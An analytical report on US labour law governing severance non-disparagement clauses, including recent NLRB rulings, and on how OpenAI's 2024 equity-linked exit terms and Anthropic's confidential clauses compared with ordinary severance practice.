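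### The 2020 rule and McLaren Macomb

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The right centres on talking to colleagues about conditions, but it also covers appeals to newspapers, legislators and the public, and former employees keep it. Criticism loses its protection only if it is seriously disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue. An employer breaks the law if its conduct would reasonably tend to interfere with these rights, whatever its motive and whether or not the interference succeeds.

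For years the NLRB applied that test to the wording of severance agreements. In 2020 a Republican majority on the Board took a different approach in *Baylor University Medical Center* and *IGT*, reasoning that nobody has to accept severance and that the agreement affects only what happens after the job ends. An employer could therefore offer even a very broad clause, unless it had also pressured workers in some other way, such as by firing people for organising.

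The NLRB's decision in *McLaren Macomb and Local 40 RN Staff Council* (2023) concerned severance agreements that a Michigan hospital offered to 11 employees it let go in June 2020. The employees mainly greeted patients and visitors at its surgery centre, and all 11 signed. They promised never to say anything to the hospital's employees or the public that "could disparage or harm the image" of the hospital, its affiliates or their staff. They also promised to reveal the terms only to a spouse or professional advisers, or if legally compelled. Anyone who broke either promise would owe damages and the hospital's legal costs.

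By then the Board had a Democratic majority, and it overruled both 2020 decisions by three votes to one, HR Dive reported. It held that the wording of a clause discourages people even if the employer has a clean record. A greeter who read the hospital's agreement would think she could not tell a newspaper about working conditions. The confidentiality clause would also stop her from showing anyone the unlawful promise or comparing terms with a colleague who was still deciding whether to sign.

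The majority made the offer itself a violation, even if the employee refuses it. If only signed agreements counted, the Board could act only after someone broke a promise of silence to come forward. The majority cited an earlier case, *Clark Distribution Systems*, in which an employee had agreed not to assist with claims against his former company. When an NLRB agent contacted him during an investigation, he refused to help because he feared losing his severance pay and being sued.

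The Board also treats Section 7 rights as partly public, because workers who stay in their jobs may need help from people who have left. This is its answer to the argument that employees freely choose to take the money. A greeter may willingly agree to stay silent in exchange for payment, but her former colleagues lose her support and receive none of the money.

Marvin Kaplan, the dissenting member, called the 2020 rulings "sound, pragmatic decisions" but agreed that the hospital had broken the law by bypassing the employees' union. The Sixth Circuit ruled against the hospital on similar grounds in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024). The law firm Fredrikson explains that the court declined to decide whether the Board had been right to change the 2020 rule, because the hospital's other violations made its offer unlawful even under that rule.

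Under *McLaren Macomb*, the Board would still accept a clause that gives up Section 7 rights only in a "narrowly tailored" way, but it chose not to define that phrase. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, suggests that employers consider limiting non-disparagement to knowingly false statements, and confidentiality to trade secrets or the amount paid. A non-disparagement clause that narrow adds little to defamation law. It would deny the company most of what it wanted, including protection against the honest but slanted accounts that employers say they fear.

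### People and subjects outside the rule

The Act does not cover supervisors, independent contractors, farm labourers or domestic workers, as the National Law Review points out. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. A supervisor, whatever their job title, is someone who can use independent judgment to, for example, hire, fire, discipline or direct other people. The Act normally covers a senior engineer with nobody reporting to her, but not a team leader who decides whom to dismiss. A company can therefore offer the team leader a clause that it may not offer the engineer, although the leader probably knows more about how the company makes decisions.

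The rule also protects statements about only some subjects. An engineer who tells a reporter that her team works 80-hour weeks is talking about working conditions. If she says the company's medical app calculates the wrong dose, she probably isn't, unless she connects the fault to how the company treats its staff. The startup letter's clause is vulnerable because it covers both statements. A clause that covered only products and finances would have a much better chance of being upheld.

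State laws protect some of what the labour rule leaves out. California and Washington, for example, bar companies from using severance agreements to stop people, including supervisors, from disclosing harassment, discrimination and certain other unlawful conduct at work. A company may still require them to keep the amount it paid confidential.

Federal securities Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule does not protect statements to the press, and it covers reports about a dangerous product only if they involve a possible securities violation, such as the company misleading investors about the danger.

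### Prime Communications

The Board's general counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, changed with the administration in 2025. Thompson Coburn's *Employer-Friendly NLRB Change Seemingly on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the acting general counsel withdrew the guidance to the Board's regional offices on how to apply *McLaren Macomb*. The withdrawal did not change the law, because only the Board can overrule its own decisions. A regional office brought a new case under *McLaren Macomb* as late as September 2025.

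On 7 April 2026 the Board applied the rule again in *Prime Communications*. It adopted a judge's findings about Spencer Smith, a financial analyst at Prime, a telecoms retailer in Texas. In November 2019 a human resources representative told Smith to resign or be fired. He resigned, and Prime then offered him $5,000 to sign a severance agreement.

The agreement described its non-disparagement clause as "intended to be as broad as possible". It covered anything Smith wrote about the company, "whether true or untrue", and barred him from calling, emailing or meeting any Prime employee. Smith objected that he might have friends there. The representative said he could contact people but not discuss Prime with them, and Smith signed that day. Other employees' agreements set damages of $5,000 for each breach. Two of those agreements also prohibited employees from voluntarily helping any agency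 in a case against Prime.

The Board ordered Prime to withdraw the overbroad wording and notify all former employees who had signed it. The order imposed no fine and did not change the rest of the agreements. Smith had signed more than three years before *McLaren Macomb*, but the Board still ruled against the clauses because they had no end date and Prime had never told him that they no longer applied.

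The decision supports the rule less strongly than the result suggests. Prime did not argue in its brief to the Board that its clauses were acceptable, so the Board disregarded its objections on that point. The two Republican members, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, wrote that they applied *McLaren Macomb* only because there was no three-member majority to overrule it, and that they were open to reconsidering it. By tradition the Board needs three votes to overturn a precedent, according to Taft's *A New NLRB Majority*. On 7 August 2026, the Senate confirmed James Macy, which gave Republicans a 3–1 majority and a possible third vote to overrule the case.

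### Valley Radiology and the proposed new test

Benesch's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (2026) reports that on 26 August the general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed *McLaren Macomb* among the decisions she wanted the Board to reverse. She is using the case *Valley Radiology* to seek that reversal.

Leena Mammen, a doctor at a North Carolina radiology practice, received a $50,000 signing bonus as a loan that the practice would forgive month by month. When she resigned in July 2023, she still owed $25,000. The practice offered to cancel the debt if she released her claims and accepted non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. She did not sign the agreement or repay the money, and she filed a charge with the NLRB.

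In *Valley Radiology, P.A. and Leena Mammen, an Individual*, the practice conceded that both clauses were unlawful under *McLaren Macomb* and said it would ask the Board to overrule that decision. Giannasi (2026) ruled against the practice because a judge has to follow existing Board law. He ordered the practice to make a new offer without the two clauses but would not make it forgive the loan.

*Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to the Respondent's Exceptions*, written by Bandini and dated 5 May, sets out Carey's position. Carey wants the Board to forbid a clause only if it explicitly waives Section 7 rights and is not narrowly tailored. General words such as "disparage" would no longer be enough to make a clause unlawful. If the Board rejects that test, she would prefer the 2020 rule to the present one.

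The table compares how the three tests treat an offer from a company that has committed no other labour violation.

| Promise in the agreement | 2020 rule | *McLaren Macomb* | Carey's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the signer's own existing claims | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Do not disparage the company, with no mention of agencies | Lawful | Unlawful if broad | Lawful |
| Do not disparage the company, and speak to agencies only under a subpoena or court order | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
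| Do not reveal the agreement's terms | Lawful | Unlawful if broad | Usually lawful |
| Do not help other employees with cases before the NLRB | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Mammen's non-disparagement clause fails Carey's test because of its exception, which allowed truthful testimony under a subpoena or court order in an "administrative proceeding". Bandini infers that the clause otherwise applies to dealings with agencies, and that Mammen could not have volunteered information to help a colleague. But a clause that banned disparagement without mentioning agencies would pass, as the startup letter probably would. This is odd because a worker who reads an unqualified ban has even less reason to think she may call the NLRB.

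Bandini replies that employees don't read contracts with labour law in mind, and would take a general clause to forbid public statements that hurt the company's reputation, but not statements in support of a labour dispute. That is believable for a private call to an agency, but much less so for a laid-off recruiter who wants to post that her company cheated people out of severance. Her post is about pay but also hurts the company's reputation, so an ordinary reader would conclude that the clause forbids it.

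The brief also argues that severance supports people between jobs, so workers lose out if close regulation prevents agreements that both sides want. This would be a serious harm if companies stopped paying severance when they could not buy silence. But most would probably keep paying, because the release of claims is valuable to them on its own, as Amazon's quick retreat in 2001 suggests.

The new majority overturned a precedent for the first time in September 2026, in a case about how far employers may discipline workers for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. It does not appear to have ruled on *Valley Radiology* by late October. Until it does, *McLaren Macomb* binds employers, as the law firm Jackson Lewis reminded them after Carey's memorandum. The majority seems likely to overturn *McLaren Macomb*, though it would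 need all three Republican votes.

The Board usually applies a new standard to every pending case. A judge found Meta's 2022 agreement unlawful under a rule adopted after the layoffs, but the same practice could help Meta if the rule changes again before the Board decides the company's appeal.

Companies have had little reason to rewrite their templates while they wait. Soon after *McLaren Macomb*, lawyers at Fisher Phillips, a firm that represents employers, wrote in an article quoted by HR Dive that dropping the clauses might make sense for some risk-averse employers, that a disclaimer would suit others, and that others might choose "a business-as-usual approach". Carrying on as usual is rational for a company that cares more about silence than about the law. It keeps the benefit of the clause if nobody files a charge, and otherwise will probably have to send some letters and post a notice.

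### How often companies enforce the clauses

Lawsuits over these clauses seem uncommon, though the evidence comes from people who work with the agreements rather than from a count of cases. Steinhorn and Scorah's *Laid-off workers are calling out their former employers on social media* (2023) notes that lawsuits over anonymous or group accounts are uncommon, but this does not cover people who criticise a company by name, who are a more tempting target. Natalie Groot's two recent awards in Massachusetts also suggest that lawsuits are few. In *Prime Communications*, the judge found the clauses unlawful without any evidence that the company had tried to enforce them.

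A company has good reasons not to sue over a former employee's critical post. Proving a loss is hard, and a lawsuit would bring the post to more people's attention. A lawyer's letter that quotes the agreement and asks the person to delete the post is often enough. If the person complies, the clause has worked without leaving any court record.

Other cases go to arbitration, where hearings and decisions are not normally public. Outsiders usually learn of a case only if one side talks about it or goes to court to confirm or overturn the result. Meta published its order against Wynn-Williams, but a company that won a similar order against an unknown engineer would have little reason to publish it. A search of court records would therefore undercount enforcement by an unknown amount.

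Even a perfect count of lawsuits would be hard to interpret. A company that never sues may not care about the clause, or everyone who signed may have obeyed it.

### How an unenforced clause can still deter

The Clark employee is a good example of deterrence because his former company did not have to do anything. He refused to help the agency that asked him, even though the clause was unlawful and that agency could have told him so.

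Steinhorn and Scorah describe similar fear among people who contact Lioness. Some employees of a startup agreed to write anonymously about a layoff that they believed had fallen hardest on women, people of colour and pregnant workers. Out of fear, they used alias email accounts even to share fairly harmless information. A man who had left a religious organisation discovered that it was spreading falsehoods about his departure, but he was afraid to correct them.

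Two people whose business is helping workers speak out chose these stories, so the stories cannot show how common the fear is. They also leave out anyone whom a clause silenced completely, because they come only from people who asked Lioness for help.

Former employees can reasonably fear a lawsuit and stay silent even if the company rarely, or perhaps never, sues. Suppose someone received $30,000 for signing and thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the company will try to take it back over a critical post. The expected loss from posting is $600, before legal fees. Most people gain only some satisfaction from posting, and they may well have spent the severance on rent.

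Signers also find it hard to discover that a clause is weak. Smith learned what his agreement meant from the company's representative. Prime later said it had assured the NLRB, before the agency brought its case, that his clauses were "no longer in effect". But the judge found that nobody at Prime had told Smith, so he could have gone on obeying them.

### Whether most signers have anything to say

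Defenders of the clauses can reply that most people who sign would not have criticized the company anyway, since they bear no particular grudge and are looking for another job. Bandini makes a related legal argument that former employees usually have no personal stake in conditions at their old workplace because they will not benefit from improvements there. She makes an exception for helping the NLRB with investigations, since former employees are often useful witnesses when current employees are too scared to talk.

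Her argument overlooks the subjects that matter most just after a layoff. People who have lost their jobs have a stake in whether the company chose them fairly and paid them what it paid others. They may also meet the same managers again at another company.

Most signers probably had nothing to add, but the Glassdoor study by Sockin and colleagues suggests that this was not true of everyone. Average ratings fell after three states restricted NDAs that hide unlawful conduct, so at least some people had been holding back. The fall was only about 6 percent, which fits a workforce in which most people had little to say and a minority had a good deal. Publicity about the new laws may also have prompted some of the reviews, and the study cannot isolate people who signed in exchange for severance.

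If a company lays off 8,000 people and only 1 percent of them know something that customers, job seekers or the public would want to hear, the clause still covers 80 such people. Nearly all the clause's value to the company, and nearly all the harm it does, comes from their silence.

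## How OpenAI's exit terms differed from ordinary severance

The Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Ordinary severance agreements do not put earned pay at risk, and they offer the signer new money. Some readers replied that such paperwork was normal for the industry, and they were right about several of the terms, including the lack of an end date and the secrecy.

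### How the paperwork worked

OpenAI was then a private company valued at about $80 billion, and its employees often expected to earn more from equity than from salary. They held the equity as units in a holding company. By default, a quarter of a grant vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for these units. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims" covering matters up to their departure, in a form the company found acceptable. If they did not, the company would cancel all their units, including the vested ones.

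An employee who noticed this clause on joining would have expected to give up any lawsuits and keep the equity. OpenAI (2024) gave a person who had resigned a short letter that confirmed the resignation and repeated the 60-day rule. The accompanying "General Release" included the promise not to sue, but it also required the signer to avoid disparaging OpenAI to "any third party", keep the terms secret "now and forever", and take disputes to private arbitration.

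In return for signing, the employee would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". OpenAI offered nothing else. If the employee later broke the non-disparagement or confidentiality terms, OpenAI could take back the units and recover its legal costs.

The release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days, although the equity contract allowed 60. Vox, which published the documents in a second article on 22 May 2024, described two employees who asked for more time. One asked for another week and was told that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. The other asked for two weeks, and a representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity. "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book," the representative wrote. Under the equity contract, missing the seven-day deadline did not cancel any equity, because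 the employee still had 53 days to sign a release. But OpenAI would have to provide a new one.

A third employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents that replaced the threat to cancel his equity with a threat to exclude him from future tender offers. The equity contract let the company decide who could take part in these sales, and holders could not transfer units in any other way without its consent. A former employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had not even let them donate their units. Someone excluded from tender offers could therefore hold units worth millions on paper with no way to turn them into cash, while OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not taken the units away.

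### The terms compared with ordinary severance

The ordinary terms in this table come from the startup letter, Meta's 2022 agreement and the surveys and practices described earlier.

| Feature | Ordinary severance agreement | OpenAI's exit documents | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What refusal costs | Severance pay not yet earned | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | Exceptional |
| New money | Usually weeks or months of pay | None | Exceptional |
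| Who has to sign | Mainly people who are laid off or dismissed and want severance | People who resigned, if they had vested units | Stricter than usual |
| Duration of non-disparagement | Often no end date | No end date | Ordinary |
| Secrecy | Terms confidential | Terms confidential | Ordinary |
| Time to decide | At least 21 days for a valid age-claims release at 40 or over; no federal minimum for others | Seven days | Stricter than usual |
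| Company's discretion over equity | Employee ordinarily keeps vested stock | Company could cancel units in some cases, buy them back or block their sale | Exceptional |

The lifelong duration was one of the most ordinary of OpenAI's exit terms, though it attracted much of the criticism in 2024. The startup letter and Meta's agreement also had no end date, nor did 85 percent of the non-disparagement clauses that Kalfen found in chief executives' contracts.

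OpenAI's non-disparagement clause was milder than Meta's in some respects. Meta prohibited any "critical" comment, whereas OpenAI prohibited disparaging or derogatory statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". OpenAI also let signers report to government agencies and use their right under labour law to act together over working conditions, while Meta's savings clause covered only dealings with the National Labor Relations Board. However, OpenAI's clause protected its "equity holders" as well as the company and its staff, so it may have restricted what signers could say about OpenAI's investors. The clause had no exception for telling a journalist that an AI model was dangerous.

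The secrecy clause was also ordinary, at least in its wording. It covered the agreement's "terms and monetary settlement amount", so a signer could arguably admit to having signed a release, although Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a violation. As with the startup letter, a signer could not mention the promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI's clause was more generous than that letter in letting signers talk to a lawyer, an accountant and close family, but it made them liable if one of those people told anyone else.

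*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* says that exit agreements rarely prevent people from disclosing that the agreement exists, but the templates suggest that confidentiality clauses with much the same effect are common. Still, the secrecy at OpenAI probably misled more people than it would after a layoff. Most people know that severance comes with paperwork, so they may suspect that a laid-off engineer has agreed to keep quiet, but they had much less reason to suspect this of someone who resigned from OpenAI without severance.

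Companies sometimes seek silence from people who resign. The Denver startup offered its marketing director new money for it in 2001, but OpenAI offered no payment when it sought silence from a person who had resigned. OpenAI's letter applied the release requirement to anyone with vested units.

The seven-day deadline is harder to compare, because nobody seems to have surveyed how long technology companies normally give people to sign. But OpenAI's release listed age-discrimination claims, and federal law requires that workers aged 40 or over get at least 21 days to consider waiving those. Unless OpenAI used a different version for older staff, that part of the release would probably have been invalid for them. A week is also very little time to find a lawyer and decide on a lifelong promise when refusing could cost millions of dollars.

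### Whether OpenAI gave anything in return

Vested equity normally cannot serve as consideration for a new promise, because the company already owes it to the employee. OpenAI's best counterargument is that its employees never had an unconditional right to their vested units. The equity contract had always made keeping the units conditional on signing a release, so letting someone keep them gave that person something of value.

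This defence is reasonable for the promise not to sue, which the equity contract mentioned, but weaker for the promise not to criticise OpenAI. The contract described a release of claims about past matters, and an employee could hardly have foreseen that OpenAI would include a lifelong restriction on future speech. OpenAI could cite its right to approve the form of the release, but if that right let it add any promise it liked, the employee had agreed in advance to whatever terms OpenAI chose.

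The equity contract also barred the company from using the release to reduce a departing employee's rights over actions or omissions after they left. This was probably meant to preserve legal claims, but a former employee could cite it against a promise about future speech. The former employee at METR later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. No court appears to have decided the question.

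Vox asked four experts in employment and labour law whether OpenAI's conduct was "by the book", and quoted one of them, the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". One lawyer's opinion is limited evidence of industry practice, but it fits the agreements and templates described earlier, which offer severance in exchange for silence and do not threaten vested stock. It also fits Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), which describes nondisclosure agreements as standard at many technology companies and reports that some OpenAI employees objected to the link between non-disparagement and their shares.

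OpenAI's other powers over equity were somewhat narrower than Vox suggested. Vox reported that the company could reduce the vested equity of any employee it terminated to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Under the contract, OpenAI has that discretion only when it removes a holder for certain listed reasons. But one of these reasons is that the company has decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, which OpenAI could have tried to use against a prominent critic.

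OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time for the units' fair market value. A buyout is much less severe than cancellation because the person receives cash, but they lose any later growth in the company's value. Private companies have an ordinary reason to control their tender offers, since they have to find buyers and set a price, but OpenAI was unusual in threatening to use that control to get a signature.

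### What a leaver stood to lose

A laid-off worker who refuses an ordinary severance agreement worth $100,000, the amount in the earlier Meta example, gives up money they had not yet earned but keeps their final wages and vested stock. By contrast, someone leaving OpenAI with $2 million in vested units (an illustrative figure) risks losing pay for work they have already done if they refuse to sign.

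Whether the money is new or already belongs to the employee matters more than whether the amount is $100,000 or $2 million. If OpenAI had offered a departing engineer $2 million in new money to stay quiet, the offer would have been extraordinarily generous, and the engineer could have refused it and been no worse off. OpenAI instead put existing equity at risk, which let it seek the same promise at no cost to itself. Because the engineer could lose that equity by refusing, the defence that severance is a free exchange fails here.

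Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in 2024, refused to sign the company's exit agreement because he wanted to be able to speak freely. He believed at the time that he was giving up equity that TIME valued at about $2 million, which made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so.

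So much money was at stake that OpenAI's threat could be effective even if the company was unlikely to carry it out. A 2 percent chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $40,000, while the same chance of having to repay $100,000 in severance is an expected loss of $2,000. The OpenAI employee might also have little cash to fall back on, because the units could not in practice be sold until the next tender offer.

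People with millions of dollars in equity can hire lawyers, and they can find another well-paid job more easily than a recruiter who needs severance for the rent. But being well paid does not help much when most of the pay is in units that the employer controls. Although three of the employees Vox described asked for more time or legal advice, Vox reported that most former employees gave in under the pressure.

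It is less clear how much criticism the agreements prevented. The former employee at METR wrote that it had probably never occurred to them that OpenAI could take their equity, and that they had assumed reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. They thought criticism was discouraged more by ordinary confidentiality agreements, researchers' wish to appear neutral, and informal retaliation by AI companies. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who was bound by the agreement until recently, argued in the same discussion that enforcing it would have looked terrible for OpenAI, so its effect depended on how constrained each person felt. Some signers may not have noticed the non-disparagement clause.

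These accounts are evidence that OpenAI had not silenced everyone who left, but they come from people willing to discuss the matter publicly. Those who felt most constrained were the least likely to do so.

### What OpenAI's leaders said and signed

In its first reply to Piper, OpenAI said it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

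Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology the next day, 18 May. He repeated that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He said the provision should never have been there, and that he "did not know this was happening" but should have.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI ever cancelled a former employee's vested units for refusing to sign, but most people signed, so it had little occasion to. The company had threatened to do so in its standard letter and repeated the threat in emails to people who hesitated. Altman's assurance also did not cover tender offers. When Vox asked about those, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That answer did not address whether their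 ability to sell depended on what they had signed.

Altman's claim that he had not known is harder to assess. He signed the equity contract of 10 April 2023, which contains the 60-day rule, three times, once for the company that managed the equity and twice for the people who held it. His signatures make him formally responsible for the rule but do not prove that he knew about it, because it is on page 51 of a dense legal document and chief executives often sign contracts they have not read in full. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the contract without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

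Jason Kwon's signature is harder to explain. Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer and formerly its general counsel, told employees that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote. Yet he had signed the exit letter, which is short and states the 60-day rule in one plain sentence. A general counsel could have approved a standard letter without thinking about its consequences, but he could hardly have missed the rule if he read it. The release was in the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

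Altman's knowledge came into question again in April 2025, when 12 former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov's declaration is evidence from a former insider, but he had since joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The signed documents remain better evidence, but they don't show how much Altman knew.

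### The release of former staff

OpenAI gave up most of its claims within a week of Piper's first article. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from their existing promises not to disparage it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. CNBC (2024), which saw the message, reported that OpenAI also promised not to enforce other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they might have agreed to. A non-solicitation term typically restricts a person from recruiting former colleagues or taking business from an old employer.

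OpenAI backed down about as quickly as Amazon did after its laid-off staff protested in 2001. OpenAI had more to undo because it was releasing people who had already signed. It also apologised for keeping the wording so long.

The messages did not all release people from the same things. According to comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, some said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Others released the person only from non-disparagement and non-solicitation, which left the secrecy clause in place. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 got this second version and wanted to acknowledge it publicly, but realised this would reveal that the non-disparagement clause had existed. They asked the human resources department for permission, which it gave. Others who received the same wording may have kept quiet.

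Former employees also reasonably wondered whether an email was enough to release them, because the agreement, which OpenAI's own lawyers wrote, required both sides to sign any amendment. But OpenAI would have great difficulty enforcing a promise after publicly releasing people from it, especially against someone who had spoken out because of the release. The threat over tender offers was a more practical worry. OpenAI did not promise in its May statements that people could sell their units regardless of what they signed or said, and Vox urged the company to make that commitment.

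### How many people had signed

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. Its writers compiled a list of former staff, partly from AI Watch data, and reasoned that most people facing such pressure would sign. The figure is therefore a rough count of people who had left, and the writers had no signed agreements to check it against.

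The list was incomplete, so the true number could be higher. But it also included people who had never signed, and the writers removed three of them after they said so. One was Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Irving had left before any OpenAI equity vested and had never had a non-disparagement agreement with the company. The person from 2017 had signed one when OpenAI was still only a non-profit and had no equity it could threaten to take away. The number of people who promised silence to keep vested units must therefore be smaller than the total who promised silence. "Several hundred" is plausible for either group, but nobody outside OpenAI can give a more precise figure.

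The writers worried most about former employees who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments. Someone assessing OpenAI's models might have promised not to disparage the company, and the secrecy clause would have kept the public from learning of the conflict. Hilton thought the post interpreted part of the agreement too broadly. Hilton also pointed out that people in such jobs usually have another reason not to criticise AI companies publicly, because they want to avoid seeming partisan. That makes the non-disparagement clause less likely to have changed what they said, but the conflict of interest remains, because an evaluator's judgement is useful only if others can trust that the evaluator is free to give an unfavourable one.

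At first only five people publicly reported that OpenAI had released them, so some suspected that the company had quietly left others bound. Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had widely withdrawn the agreements. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the announcement later told her that OpenAI had released them, and she had heard from many others since. People who had signed before 2019 did not always receive a message, but those she knew of got a release if they asked for one. Piper's account is much better evidence than the small number of public statements, since most people don't want to announce their legal position.

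The exception for mutual clauses left some people bound. Piper named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, as one of them, and thought the OpenAI executives who had left to found Anthropic were probably bound too. A mutual clause is normally an advantage for the worker, but at OpenAI it kept people under a promise from which the company had released almost everyone else. OpenAI could have released them as well and still kept its own promise not to disparage them, but it chose to leave both promises in force.

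## How Anthropic's and other AI developers' terms compare

Anthropic also asked departing employees not to disparage it, but it paid them to agree and said it never put their vested equity at risk. Its terms were therefore much closer to ordinary severance than OpenAI's were. They became public in early July 2024, about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement terms.

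### Anthropic's statement and the dispute over it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that he had private information about Anthropic's exit terms. He said he was confident the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about it and never to reveal that promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied from a new, unverified account. Jack Clark, another co-founder, then confirmed on Twitter that the reply was the company's official position.

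McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, and that doing so would be "highly unusual". Since 1 June 2024 it had been removing the terms from its standard agreements. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

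Habryka disputed an aside in which McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could reveal the clause. He said this seemed to be "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade any mention of the clause. McCandlish answered that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one. Habryka objected that this did not answer his question of whether Anthropic had asked people to sign such agreements.

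Neel Nanda, a researcher who worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, published the relevant clauses of his agreement in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. In one, both sides promise to keep confidential "the terms and existence of this agreement". Nanda did not think he was the employee Habryka had in mind, so at least one other person had probably signed something similar.

It is less clear whether McCandlish lied. Other Anthropic agreements may have been ambiguous, like the startup letter, and a co-founder might not have read every version. His second comment is harder to excuse, because Habryka had already told him exactly what was wrong with the first, and he still did not say plainly that the company had used secret non-disparagement clauses.

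### Which of Anthropic's terms were ordinary

Nanda was paid cash to sign, as in an ordinary severance agreement. He had no equity, so his case is not evidence of how Anthropic treated people who did. The evidence on that point is the company's own statement and Habryka's acknowledgement that he knew of nothing at Anthropic like OpenAI's threat to vested equity. Habryka's acknowledgement carries some weight because he was a critic with inside sources.

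In some respects the agreement was better for the signer than the startup letter. The non-disparagement clause was mutual, which employers seldom accept, and it had exceptions for reporting crimes to the police, reporting breaches to regulators, and making "protected disclosures" under British whistleblowing law. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated changes to other parts of the agreement. Nanda thought this was quite unusual. It would be in an American layoff, but UK employers often pay for independent advice because an employee generally cannot sign away statutory employment claims without it.

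The secrecy clause was somewhat stricter than the startup letter's because it also covered the agreement's existence and the circumstances that led to Nanda's departure.

Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses in some of its foreign employment contracts. This may be the most unusual of its terms, though it attracted the least attention. A member of Y Combinator's private forum had advised that such a clause in the documents people sign on joining would be a warning sign. A new hire has to agree to it before knowing how the company behaves, and can refuse only by turning down the job. McCandlish did not say which countries or how many people this involved.

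He also did not say whether Anthropic offered people money to sign when they resigned. One employee who left in mid-2023 said he received no such offer. If Anthropic paid severance mainly to people it dismissed, as most companies do, then terms included "by default in severance agreements" could have applied to a small share of departing employees.

OpenAI did more than Anthropic to tell people they were free of their non-disparagement terms. It wrote to its former employees, and Bloomberg reported that it also notified current staff. Anthropic's public announcement was a forum comment that gave an address signers could write to. Nanda wrote to the company, which released him from both the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses.

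However, Anthropic handled mutual clauses better than OpenAI, which left them binding on both sides. McCandlish said Anthropic would continue to honour its own promises under mutual agreements, so Nanda can criticise the company, but it presumably still may not disparage him.

### AI staff at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta lay off AI researchers along with other employees, and no separate severance agreement for AI staff at any of the three appears to be public. Judging from American layoffs, researchers presumably get the same agreement as other employees, but this may not be true for those who work in other countries or whose laboratory has its own contracts.

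The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct sets out how its employees can raise concerns. Shared conduct rules make shared exit terms more likely but don't prove that they exist. In 2022, investors were unsure whether Google's published exception for harassment and discrimination claims applied to DeepMind.

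DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the American labour rule against broad clauses does not apply. Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, however, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a warning that somebody's health or safety is in danger. American labour law protects such a warning only if it is connected to working conditions. The British Act protects a report to a regulator much more readily than one to a newspaper, so a DeepMind researcher who had signed a clause like Nanda's could probably tell a regulator about a dangerous model, but would take a real risk by telling a journalist.

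Microsoft's 2022 promise about confidentiality does not help a researcher in London, because it covers only workers in the United States.

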